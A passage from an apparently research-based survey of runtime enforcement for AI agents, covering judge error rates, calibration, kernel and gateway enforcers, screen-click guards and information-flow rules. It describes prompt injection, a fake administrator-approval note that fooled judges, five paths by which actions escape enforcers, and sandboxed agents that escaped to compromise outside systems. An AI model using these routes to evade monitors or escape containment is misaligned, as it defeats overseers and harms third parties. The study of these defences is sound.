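$$\alpha(\theta)=\Pr[s\ge\theta\mid\text{compliant}],\qquad \beta(\theta)=\Pr[s<\theta\mid\text{violation}]$$

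The *false-alarm rate* $\alpha$ is the share of compliant actions that the enforcer blocks, and the *miss rate* $\beta$ is the share of violations that it allows. False alarms violate transparency and misses violate soundness, so an enforcer with a fallible judge usually guarantees neither.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives the judge's *ROC curve*. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, for any given information about an action, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate. No combination of judges that uses only that information can achieve a lower one. This limit applies to a single decision, so it doesn't determine how well an enforcer performs over a session if blocking changes what the agent proposes next, as it did when Ray reran agents with blocking switched on.

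Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows the trade-off in a commercial product. A fast filter checks each call that needs review, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, the model reasons about it at length and may allow it.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
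| With the longer review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The longer review can only release calls, so it cannot reduce misses. It removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the miss rate on real dangerous actions. That miss rate is imprecise because the sample has only 52 actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried different instructions to fix this, but none did more good than harm.

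Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the same product on requests designed to be ambiguous about what the user had authorised. The product let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, a miss rate of 81.0%, and its false-alarm rate was 19.8%. The classifier never checked 93 of the 253 actions in the test, including some of the misses, because Anthropic's design lets the agent edit files inside the project without its approval. Still, the gap between 17% and 81.0% shows how much a miss rate depends on the test cases. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and reports that its miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

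Other judges also make mistakes about context. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a judge to check individual tool calls, sorts 575 of the judge's errors by cause. Of the 307 false alarms, 79 came from runs in which the agent had safely handled suspicious material. The 268 misses had more varied causes. The judge failed to recognise malicious intent in 19.8% of them. Three other causes each accounted for 17.5%: misunderstanding tools, misjudging authorisation or privacy limits, and missing risks that built up over several steps.

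### Twenty-three judges on the same cases

Ray had 23 models score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, made up of 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 goals that an attacker might plant in a document. The models included small open models, commercial models and safety classifiers.

Ray summarises each ROC curve by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant case. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. The 23 judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. Larger models weren't reliably better, and no judge was clearly better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model with an AUC of 0.813. With so few cases, however, differences of about 0.1 could have gone undetected.

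These scores understate what a judge could do in practice, because the models saw only the instructions, without the tool calls or the events before them. Some of the attacker's goals look harmless unless the judge knows who asked for them. On a much smaller set of hand-written tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.98 on a rule nearly the same as R3. Sending personal data to a stranger is apparently easier to recognise than an attacker's goal with no context.

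To isolate the effect of context, Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and text. The instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output, which has no authority, in the other. A judge that looked only at the call would do no better than chance. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised case the higher score in 116 pairs, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and scored the other 108 as ties. Good judgement therefore depends on the context the judge receives as well as on the model, because the call alone may not show whether it was authorised.

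A judge's accuracy on one kind of violation is also a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, caught 85% of the violations in Ray's hand-written set but only 54% of the AgentDojo attacks, with about the same false-alarm rate on both.

### A certified threshold may block everything

A company might accept some misses if it could be sure of their rate. Ray applies *conformal calibration*, a statistical method that chooses the threshold from known examples. The company collects $n$ violations, has the judge score them, and decides what chance $\delta$ of an unsafe session it will tolerate. If each session has at most $H$ checks, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of the $n$ scores, where

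$$k=\left\lfloor\frac{(n+1)\,\delta}{H}\right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. With this threshold, the probability of an unsafe session is at most $\delta$, averaged over possible calibration sets. The guarantee holds even with a poor judge and for any distribution of scores, as long as future violations resemble the ones in the calibration set.

If $k$ rounds down to zero, no threshold meets the target, and the enforcer has to block everything. This happened to all 23 judges when Ray set the target at 5%. Ray used 17 of the 35 violations for calibration and the rest for testing. With one check per session, $(17+1)\times 0.05$ is 0.9, which rounds down to zero. The certificate is valid because an enforcer that blocks everything misses no violations, but it is useless because the enforcer also blocks every permitted action.

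At a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed only 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of the compliant cases. At 20%, its measured miss rate was 13.8%, but the statistical uncertainty extended to 26.4%. Across all judges and four targets, Ray obtained 92 results:

- In 24, the enforcer blocked everything.
- In 26, the miss rate was within the target even after allowing for uncertainty.
- In 42, the measured rate was within the target, but the uncertainty extended beyond it.

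More examples would help, but long sessions require a lot of them. To keep the risk below 10% over 20 checks, the company needs at least 199 known violations before the formula gives a threshold that doesn't block everything. For a 5% risk over 200 checks, it needs at least 3,999. Calibrating on whole sessions removes the factor $H$, but the company must then collect complete sessions that resemble its future ones.

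An attacker can also make future violations differ from the calibration set. Ray added a short note to the judges' input claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. The note would not affect R2, because the counter depends only on the recipient, the amount and the date. Anthropic's classifier has some protection against such claims because it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs.

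### Small error rates over long sessions

A single false alarm may be only a nuisance, but an agent can make hundreds of calls in one session. If each check has a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks of compliant actions is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

The table applies this formula to a 1% rate and to the two rates that Anthropic measured.

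| False-alarm rate per check | 5 checks | 20 checks | 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2% | 8% | 55% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 36% | 83% | nearly 100% |

A judge that wrongly objects to 1% of compliant calls will interrupt most sessions of 200 calls. Some evaluations count false alarms per call and others per session, which makes their results hard to compare. *DreamGuard* (2026), for example, counts a whole safe run as a false alarm if the judge objects to any step in it.

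Errors in one session are unlikely to be fully independent. If the assistant works all day on a file that looks suspicious, the judge may flag most of its calls and none in other sessions, so false alarms cluster in fewer sessions than the formula predicts. At a 1% false alarm rate, anywhere from 1% to 100% of 200-check sessions could in principle have a false alarm. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one block, whether right or wrong.

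Misses accumulate as well, but only over attempted violations. If a judge misses 17% of dangerous actions and an agent attempts five, the chance that at least one gets through is 61%, again assuming independence. Human reviewers also get worse as a session goes on. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

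The company can limit these errors by using the judge less. R1 and R2 need only exact tests, and R3 concerns only emails to outsiders. If a session has 200 calls and five of them are such emails, the judge runs only five times. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one wrongful block is then about 5%, instead of 87% if the judge ran on every call.

When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the judge is good. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous, and the judge has a 0.4% false-alarm rate and a 17% miss rate. In 100,000 calls, it catches 83 dangerous ones and wrongly blocks about 400 safe ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from common agent monitors were on safe runs. True and false alarms often had similar scores, so raising the threshold would not have separated them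 cleanly.

### Turning open text into fixed records

In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) try to keep judgement out of the final decision. Their enforcer describes each tool call with a set of records, each with a short list of possible values. The rules refer only to these values, never to the original text.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and an incoming email contains a different account number. Ordinary software can record that the call moves money and that the user's task permits payments. A language model then classifies the account's role as "payment payee" and labels the account number's source with one of six options, which include the user's own request, a calculation from the task, and untrusted content. If the model chooses "untrusted content", a fixed rule blocks the payment.

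Tool calls can vary without limit, but the records have finitely many combinations of values, so software can check the rules completely before deployment. Zhang and colleagues use the logic solver Z3 to search for a combination that the rules permit but a stated security requirement forbids. If Z3 finds one, a language model revises the rules. If it finds none, the rules meet the requirement for every possible set of records.

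They tested the enforcer against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. On AgentDojo, between 3.1% and 6.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the model that ran the agent, and none succeeded with ActGov. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, between 3.6% and 11.1% of attacks succeeded without a defence and at most 0.7% with ActGov. Some agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks with ActGov. DeepSeek-v4-pro's completion rate on AgentDyn fell from 76.7% to 60.0%, while Qwen3.6-flash's stayed at 66.7%.

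The rules were closely fitted to the tools and tasks used to develop them. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of the ordinary tasks.

Judgement is now needed to fill in the records rather than to make the decision. At least eight of the 19 published rules use a value that a language model helps to fill in. If the model records that the attacker's account number came from the user, the enforcer applies every rule correctly and still approves the payment. Z3's check covers all possible records, but not whether a record is true.

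The change still helps, because "where did this number come from?" is a narrower question than "is this payment safe?", and a hidden instruction can't alter the rules themselves. The low attack success rates suggest that the model usually filled in the records well enough. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it chose a wrong value, and they used the benchmarks' attacks, not ones designed to mislead the model at this step.

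The method helps less with R3 because a record such as "contains personal data: yes or no" only restates the rule, and someone still has to fill it in. ActGov can recognise passwords and access keys without a language model because they have a typical form, which a sentence like "Ana is seeing a cardiologist on Tuesday" lacks.

*PerMIT* (2026) protects an agent's long-term memory with a gate whose security theorems a proof checker has verified. With the gate and theorems unchanged, the false-alarm rate depended on the source of the answers the gate received. The rate was zero with perfect answers and between 9% and 14% when a language model checked the entries itself, depending on the model. With two small models as separate verifiers, it ranged from 8% to 32%.

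### Removing the judge

Since the judge causes so much uncertainty, a company might prefer to use only fixed rules. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) tested what would be lost. Its enforcer, part of an experimental operating system, checks calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Five of its six checks are fixed and cover the call's format, the agent's trust level, the rate of calls, known attack phrases, and 12 written policy principles. In the sixth, a language model compares how likely "safe" and "dangerous" are as descriptions of the call.

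Son ran the system on 101 tool calls, 37 dangerous and 64 harmless. With all six checks, it missed 7 dangerous calls and blocked 9 harmless ones. Without the language model, it missed 27 dangerous calls. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of dangerous calls caught, fell from 0.789 to 0.357. These scores imply that the fixed checks alone also blocked 9 harmless calls, so on this test the model caught 20 more dangerous calls with no increase in false alarms. The model took about 358 milliseconds per call, compared with 11 microseconds for everything else.

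The test set is small, and Son both built the system and labelled the calls. There were no extra false alarms in this test, but there may be on other material. The same language model wrongly flagged 86.4% of a standard set of 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous.

The model also missed calls that were dangerous because of facts not included in their text. In an earlier run, it approved a shell loop that added a dot to the start of every file name in a folder. The dot hides a file, and this folder held a web server's public files, but the command itself looks like routine renaming.

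## Choosing the level at which an action is described and checked

An enforcer that monitored the file system would have detected part of what Son's language model missed. It would have received an event for every file the shell loop renamed, but no sign that the files belonged to a website. Lower-level checks generally cover more of an agent's actions but provide less information about what those actions mean.

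Two assumptions of classical enforcement conflict over where to put the enforcer. One is that every relevant action reaches the enforcer, which makes deep in the operating system the best place for it, because nearly every action has to pass through there. The other is that rules use the same units as the enforcer's input, which favors a place near the user's request, because people write rules about emails, payments and tests.

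### One commit at five levels

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent, "Commit the code." A commit saves the current state of a project's files in a history kept by a program called Git. The project requires the tests to pass before anyone commits. The agent runs `finish.sh`, a script it has written that tidies the files and then commits them.

| Level | What an enforcer receives | What it can tell | What it can't tell |
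|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Commit the code" | what the developer wants | which files and commands this will involve |
| Tool call | `run_shell("./finish.sh")` | the tool, its argument and the conversation so far | what the script does |
| Shell command | `git commit -m "$MESSAGE"`, if the enforcer reads the script | that the text describes a commit | what the variable stands for, and which program `git` will start |
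| Process | the program `git` starts with the argument `commit` | the program, its final arguments and the process that started it | whether the developer asked for this |
| System call | files in the project's `.git` folder open and change | exactly which files change | that the changes amount to a commit |

A *system call* is a program's request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls files, processes and network connections. There is no system call specifically for committing, and Git also writes to the `.git` folder when it downloads a colleague's work, so an enforcer that checks system calls would find it hard to tell a commit from a download. An enforcer that checks tool calls would have to read `finish.sh` to find the commit in it, and that script could start another script.

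*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term *semantic gap* for this mismatch between the level of abstraction at which people express a policy and the level at which the system can enforce it. Ordinary computers reduce the problem with layers, each suited to different rules. The operating system controls which folders a browser may write to, and the browser controls which cookies it sends to which website. An agent has no such layers and turns a sentence directly into low-level actions.

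Software can recover some of the lost meaning by linking system events back to the model's responses. *AgentSight* does this by tracking which process started which, how soon an event follows a response, and which names appear in both. In one test, an agent that was supposed to build a program followed a hidden instruction and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second language model then flagged that they didn't fit the task. This is useful for an investigation, but AgentSight only monitors. An enforcer would have had to decide before the file was sent, and if each of several hundred events needed a judge, errors would accumulate even at a low error rate.

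### Which levels a project's rules need

Zheng and colleagues measured how many real rules could be checked at each level. They extracted 2,116 statements from the agent instruction files of their 64 repositories and classified 1,361 as policies, meaning that they require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. They sorted the policies by what an enforcer would have to check.

| What the policy concerns | Share | Example |
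|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let," a choice between two ways of declaring a variable |
| A single system event | 29% | "Never push to main directly," which forbids sending changes straight to the shared main version |
| Several system events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

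Language models sorted the statements, and people confirmed the labels on a sample of 100. The collection was weighted towards recent projects about AI agents, so the shares may differ for other software.

An enforcer in the kernel can handle the last two groups, which contain 607 policies, or 45% of the total. ActPlane, the enforcer that Zheng and colleagues built, does not inspect file contents, so they leave the second group to programs that analyse source code. Explaining one's reasoning produces no system event, so only something that reads the agent's messages could check a policy about it.

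Even policies about system events seldom specify those events completely. Of the 1,127 policies about file contents or events, only 26.4% spelled out every command, path and pattern that an enforcer would need. Another 64.2% depended on the project, since "the full test suite" means different commands in different repositories. The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, such as a policy that forbids an update "without approval". Policies about several events were the least complete, and 95% of them needed project or task context.

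Rules are rarely written in the same terms as the enforcer's input, so somebody has to translate them first. ActPlane has an agent do this, because an agent that has read the repository knows which command runs the tests. An agent could write weak rules for itself, so ActPlane lets a running agent add restrictions but not remove or loosen any rule loaded before it started. Zheng and colleagues claim safety guarantees only for those earlier rules, and treat the agent's own rules as an aid to compliance.

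### Checking the commit inside the kernel

For a project written in Go, ActPlane's version of the test rule applies when any process descended from the agent starts `git` with the argument `commit`. ActPlane ends that process unless Go's test command has finished successfully since the last change to a Go source file. Earlier passes don't count because those tests ran before the code was last changed. To apply such rules, ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and network connections, and passes the labels on when one process starts another or reads a file. The rule therefore applies whether the agent commits directly or through `finish.sh`.

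A coding agent translated all 607 policies into ActPlane's language for about three cents each, and every translation compiled within two attempts. A rule can compile and still be wrong, so Zheng and colleagues tested 38 of the policies on recorded agent work. Each policy had two compliant runs and three violations. One violation used a direct tool call, another put the forbidden step in a script, and the third hid it in a supporting file with a harmless-looking entry point. After the enforcer responded, the agent could take up to five more steps, and the violation counted as resolved if the agent ended up complying.

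| Enforcer | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly disrupted, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations to the agent | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The totals reflect both the level at which ActPlane checks actions and its explanations, which tell the agent which rule it broke and how to comply. Without these explanations, ActPlane resolved fewer violations than the tool-call enforcers did. Detection rates give a better comparison of the levels. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, or 75.4% without explanations, while the three tool-call enforcers detected between 34% and 40%. All the enforcers did about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-call enforcers scored almost zero on hidden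 ones because the forbidden step never appeared in a tool call.

Most of ActPlane's remaining errors came from translation. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 wrongful disruptions, and rules that were too narrow missed violations. After the translating agent received evidence from the 28 unresolved cases and revised its rules once, ActPlane resolved 26 of those cases. This shows that the rules can be repaired after a failure, but it is little evidence of how the revised rules would do on new cases.

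A second test used 361 workplace and personal tasks that invited the agent to do something unsafe. Without enforcement, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without enforcement. The 28 unsafe cases it missed included harmful chat messages, harmful file contents and changes inside services that ActPlane wasn't monitoring, such as a database. A replay of typical agent work took 1.9% longer with 32 rules active. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4% even for a much heavier workload.

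Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule about the command name `git` doesn't match a different program that produces the same commit. The kernel still registers the files that program changes and the connections it opens, so the project could write its rule about those changes instead and forbid any update to its history until the tests pass. This rule would be harder to avoid, but it would also block some merges that the original rule allows and that people didn't mean to forbid, because merging a colleague's work updates the history too.

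### Fifteen paths and eight placements

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured coverage. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, such as a call to a remote tool, a program that the harness starts, or a direct network connection. They compared eight placements for an enforcer. One has no enforcer, three are inside the harness, one is in the kernel, and three are versions of a *gateway*, which checks traffic between the harness and its tools.

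The table shows what each kind of placement receives when the agent reads the file `/data/r.txt`, and how many of the 15 paths it should check regardless of how the system is set up.

| Placement | What it receives | Paths checked |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | the request, with the tool's name and the file's path | 1 to 3 |
| The harness's permission check | the tool's name, the path and the turn of the conversation | 5 |
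| Rule engine at the point where the harness runs tools | the path only | 5 |
| Kernel | a request to open the path, the process that made it and that process's parent | 13 |

The kernel covers the most paths but receives the least information about what an action means. Its events don't identify the tool or session, and they include activity from programs unrelated to the agent. The rule engine is an exception to this trade-off between coverage and information, because it receives less information than the permission check without covering more paths.

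Five paths escape every placement above the kernel:

- operations that the harness's own process performs directly on files or the network
- requests to another program on the same computer, which then acts for the agent
- jobs handed to a scheduler to run later
- processes that keep running after the tool call that started them has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

Adding a gateway to the harness's own checks doesn't help with these five paths, because both miss them, but it gives the enforcer more information about the calls it already checks. A kernel enforcer complements the harness's permission check better than a gateway does, because the permission check covers the only path the kernel can't cover at all, which is a tool that works entirely in the harness's memory.

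Most of these results come from analysing the designs. Toyoda and colleagues also ran all eight placements on a fixed workload of 15 actions, with an independent kernel sensor recording what happened. The outcomes matched the predictions, but the actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, including only the first of the five that escape every placement above the kernel.

The runs also showed that a real enforcer can check far fewer actions than its position in the system allows. Toyoda and colleagues used ActPlane as the kernel enforcer. It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one, and missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls in the workload. A kernel enforcer receives only the events its developers chose to monitor. The misses fit Zheng and colleagues' own finding that ActPlane overlooked some changes inside other services. They don't contradict its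 good results on scripts, where the forbidden step started a program or changed a file on the same computer.

"Checked" also means only that the action reached the enforcer, so a gateway with a badly written rule could check every call and approve them all.

Most existing products enforce constraints at the placements with narrower coverage. In Toyoda and colleagues' classification, gateways form the largest group, and ActPlane is the only enforcer listed at the kernel. The permission modes of the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI work inside the harness, at the point where it runs tools. A user who gets a prompt there is approving a tool call, which is a command line if the tool is a shell. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Claude Code adds an optional operating system sandbox to its permission rules and classifier.

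A developer who approves `./finish.sh` has approved whatever the script contains, including steps that the approval prompt doesn't show. Asking the developer to approve each system call would be more complete but useless, because nobody could judge hundreds of requests to open files.

### When the action is a click

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, receiving a screenshot and replying with an action such as a click at horizontal position 450 and vertical position 320. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ceLLMate* that the same click may open an email or delete it, depending on what is displayed. A rule that allows some coordinates and forbids others would make no sense, because the effect of clicking a given position changes with the website, the page and the screen size.

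*Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) defines a click by what it does. Let $o(s,p)$ be the outcome of clicking point $p$ when the screen is in state $s$, and let $o_b$ be the usual outcome of clicking inside the intended target $b$. The points that count as the same action are then

$$E(s,b)=\{p : o(s,p)=o_b\}$$

This set of points can differ from the box drawn around the target. Clicking the text beside a checkbox may switch it on, while clicking a point inside the drawn box may do nothing. The definition gives a sensible unit for clicks, but the study finds outcomes by clicking on a page, blocking any request that would change the server, and reloading. An enforcer for a live desktop usually can't try a click first, so it has to predict the outcome.

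A guard that checks individual clicks can at least make sure that the state hasn't changed since the agent looked. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes a guard that compares the current windows, including their order and which one is active, with those in the agent's last screenshot. If the layout has changed, the guard blocks the click and sends a new screenshot. This prevents a click meant for one window from landing in another, but doesn't determine whether the intended click was allowed.

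*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that runs outside the agent and tries to judge the click itself. The guard compares the part of the screen around the click with example pictures of permitted and restricted buttons, and it compares the agent's stated reasoning with example descriptions of permitted and restricted purposes. In the basic version, the guard blocks the click if either comparison signals danger.

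In a test on 260 screenshots from professional software, with one correct click and three misplaced ones simulated per screenshot, the best version of the guard caught 87.4% of the misplaced clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones. A harder problem is a correctly placed click on a button that serves both harmless and harmful purposes, such as "Send" or "Confirm". In 20 scenarios with plain grey buttons of this kind, the picture comparison caught none of the dangerous clicks, but the comparison of reasoning classified all 20 scenarios correctly. For example, sending stolen access keys looks the same on the screen as sending the weekly status report, but the reasoning behind the two clicks is very different.

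That result depends on the agent describing its purpose truthfully, although the guard is supposed to work even when the agent can't be trusted. In another test, the guard blocked all seven harmful actions, but it also blocked two of six harmless ones, which were sending a legitimate message and moving something to the trash as the user had asked. Liu and colleagues call these errors irreducible at the level of the click, because the button looks the same whether the action is harmful or harmless. They also acknowledge that the guard can't detect harm in typed text, such as the body of an email, or in a series of clicks that are each safe on their own.

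Meng and colleagues check the browser's requests to a website rather than the agent's clicks, because requests can be matched to named actions. When a click changes something on the website's server, the browser sends the server a request. On Amazon, for example, a request to one address shows the shopping cart and a request to another places the order. In their system, ceLLMate, the website's developers or another trusted party publish an *agent sitemap*, a list that matches such requests to named actions. The user can then set a rule that the agent may place an order only if the total is at most $50. ceLLMate checks the order request before the browser sends it, however the agent reached the button.

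A request can also lack information that a rule needs. The total for an Amazon order appears on the page but not in the request, so ceLLMate reads it from the page and stores it. If the agent changed a quantity and ordered before the page had updated, ceLLMate would check the rule against an old total. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk by slowing the agent down between actions that change something.

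With suitable rules, ceLLMate blocked the attacks in a benchmark of hidden instructions and increased response times by 7.25% to 15%. Its main drawback is that somebody has to write and update a sitemap for every website. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 operations on GitLab, a site for managing code. The method also covers only actions that send a request to a web server, so it would miss a click in a desktop program that deletes a local file.

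ceLLMate also changes what the user approves. A language model selects rules to suit the task, and the user confirms them once, including details such as the $50 limit, before the agent starts. This is closer to "commit the code" than to a click, and it spares the user a long series of prompts. But the user has to state the task precisely, because ceLLMate grants no permissions for a request that doesn't identify the websites involved.

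Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, checks actions at the level of the page element, such as a link, a button or a heading, which sits between the click and the web request. Browsers already have rules about what each kind of element can do. A link can open another page, but a plain heading can't, whatever instructions its text contains. Iqbal's enforcer, INTACT, shows the model one element at a time and allows only steps that the element supports. It also records which party's code created each element and prompts the user before the agent acts on an element from a third party.

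In a test with attacks planted on 1,091 real web pages, 12.8% of the attacks got through INTACT's planning stage, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. The restriction disrupted 3.7% of tasks. The attacks that got through could at most produce a request for the user's consent, so the remaining protection depends on how carefully users read those requests. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives little reason to expect that they will read them carefully.

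The enforcer had to record who created each element. When a third party's code adds an advertisement to a shop's page, the browser normally treats it as the shop's own content. Across 1,270 real pages, this method wrongly assigned 58.7% of third-party elements to the website. A rule about third-party content that relied on it would have missed more than half of that content, even if the enforcer had checked every click.

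### Complete mediation with several enforcers

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted, so it requires a check on every way of performing an operation. If one way lacks a check, the model can use it to bypass the checks on the others. Covering every way is hard because agents can often do the same thing through command-line programs, shells, web services or screens.

The paper illustrates this with an incident at OpenAI. During internal training and evaluation, agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could use a shared service that supplied software packages. That service could make outside requests for them, and its storage let supposedly isolated runs communicate. The agents then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

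The paper concludes that the containment was incomplete, not that containment is futile. This is plausible, but people can blame almost any escape on a missing check afterwards. The incident is weaker evidence that engineers can find every indirect route beforehand. The paper says that building and testing such systems is difficult, particularly when they depend on large general-purpose services.

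Complete mediation would also leave many attacks possible. The paper links all eleven of the real attacks it classifies to a failure to control where information flows, but only three to incomplete mediation. An enforcer that checks every command can still approve a harmful one, because the command looks harmless without a record of what the agent has read.

Several proposals therefore combine levels. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies what an enforcer should do but not where it should run. The enforcer could be a gateway, code inside the agent's software, a kernel monitor or part of the vendor's own product. Wherever it runs, it should record the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, and be able to postpone a decision when that record isn't clear enough, for example when an agent starts replacing passwords outside the usual maintenance period.

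*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) connects the tool call to the kernel directly. Fixed rules check the call first, and a language model reviews any call the rules can't settle. Before the tool starts, a separate program works out which files and network addresses the tool should need and installs that list in the kernel. The tool and every process it starts must stay within the list, and the kernel monitor pauses any process that doesn't. Afterwards, the system compares what happened with what the agent said it would do.

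The permissions at the start of this process come from three parties:

$$S_{\text{eff}}=S_{\text{dev}}\cap S_{\text{ops}}\cap S_{\text{ctx}}$$

$S_{\text{dev}}$ is the set of permissions the developer declared the agent might need, $S_{\text{ops}}$ is the set granted by the organisation running it, and $S_{\text{ctx}}$ is the set allowed in the current situation. The agent gets only the permissions that are in all three sets, so carelessly making one set too broad can't give it a permission that another set excludes.

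For the commit, the list might let `finish.sh` read the project and write to its `.git` folder, with no network access. If the script tried to upload the code, the kernel would stop it, even though the tool call showed only the script's name. The list would still allow a commit without tests, so another check would have to enforce that rule. Writing the list is easy for a commit but hard when nobody knows in advance what a script will need. Zou and colleagues argue for the design but report no experiments showing how often the list is too narrow or too wide.

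Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawLess*, connect levels by translation. People write rules about files, processes, network connections and devices, and software turns them into checks on system calls. The rules distinguish three *scopes*: scripts that the agent has downloaded, the agent itself, and the monitor that supervises both. For every object $e$, such as a file, the permissions must satisfy

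$$P(e,\text{Sandbox})\subseteq P(e,\text{Agent})\subseteq P(e,\text{Monitor})$$

so a downloaded script never has more access than the agent that runs it. A logic solver can check a set of rules against this condition before the agent starts. One permission, "visible", lets the agent refer to a password file without reading it, so that it can log in to a service while the password stays out of the model's prompt.

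ClawLess can also express a version of R1 that forbids the agent from writing to any outbound network connection once it has read a sensitive file. This would stop `weekly_report.py` from emailing its salary totals. It would also block internal email, because the rule doesn't distinguish between recipients.

To enforce R1 more precisely, the company would need at least two enforcers. The kernel can detect that the script has opened the salary file, but not who will receive an email sent through the company's mail server. The mail server has the recipient's address but no record of what the script has read. Somebody has to attach that record to the message in a format both enforcers can read. Zou and colleagues note that today's products for agents usually come as separate packages, which label the origin of data in incompatible ways.

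## Harmless actions that add up to a violation

The kernel would let `weekly_report.py` read the salary file, and the mail server would let it send an email. Only the combination breaks R1. Rules about combinations made up 16% of the policies that Zheng and colleagues collected. *STAC* (2025), a study of attacks on agents, found that leading models usually carried out chains of tool calls that looked acceptable individually but were harmful together.

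An enforcer can catch a harmful combination of actions by recording earlier actions and checking each proposed action against the record. Whether the record of a single trace is enough, as classical theory assumes, depends on how the actions combine.

### Order, accumulation and information flow

| Combination | Example | Can an automaton decide it from one trace? | What it must remember |
|---|---|---|---|
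| Order | the assistant reads a confidential file, then emails an outsider | yes | whether the read has happened |
| Accumulation | the assistant pays Ana 200 three times in a day | yes, if it has counters | a total for each recipient and day |
| Information flow | the assistant summarises a salary file, rewords the summary and emails it | no, but it can apply a stricter rule | which data may have influenced the email |

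R1 concerns order and R2 concerns accumulation, so the automata described earlier can enforce both exactly. Information flow is harder because the email might not repeat a single word or number from the file.

Suppose the assistant reads the payroll file and then writes to a caterer, "Please send the cheaper menu." Whether this reveals anything about the payroll depends on what the assistant would have written if the figures had been different. If it would have ordered the cheaper menu anyway, the caterer learns nothing about the payroll. If it orders that menu only when the payroll is high, a caterer who knows this learns that the payroll is high, even though the trace is the same as in the first case.

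The strict rule, which researchers call *noninterference*, is that changing the secret must not change what outsiders receive. Let $T$ be the set of all runs the assistant could produce, $\text{in}(t)$ everything that goes into run $t$ except the secret, and $\text{out}(t)$ everything that outsiders receive. Then the rule is

$$\text{for all } t,t'\in T:\quad \text{in}(t)=\text{in}(t')\ \Rightarrow\ \text{out}(t)=\text{out}(t')$$

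Three possible assistants show why no check on single runs can enforce it:

| Assistant | Order when the payroll is high | Order when the payroll is low | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cheaper menu | cheaper menu | yes |
| B | standard menu | standard menu | yes |
| C | cheaper menu | standard menu | no |

A rule that judged runs one at a time would have to permit every run of A and every run of B. But C's run with a high payroll is identical to A's, and its run with a low payroll is identical to B's, so the rule would permit both runs of C even though C leaks. Policies about sets of runs are called *hyperproperties*, and Elkoussy and Perez (2026) acknowledge in *AgentLTL* that their rule language for agents cannot express them.

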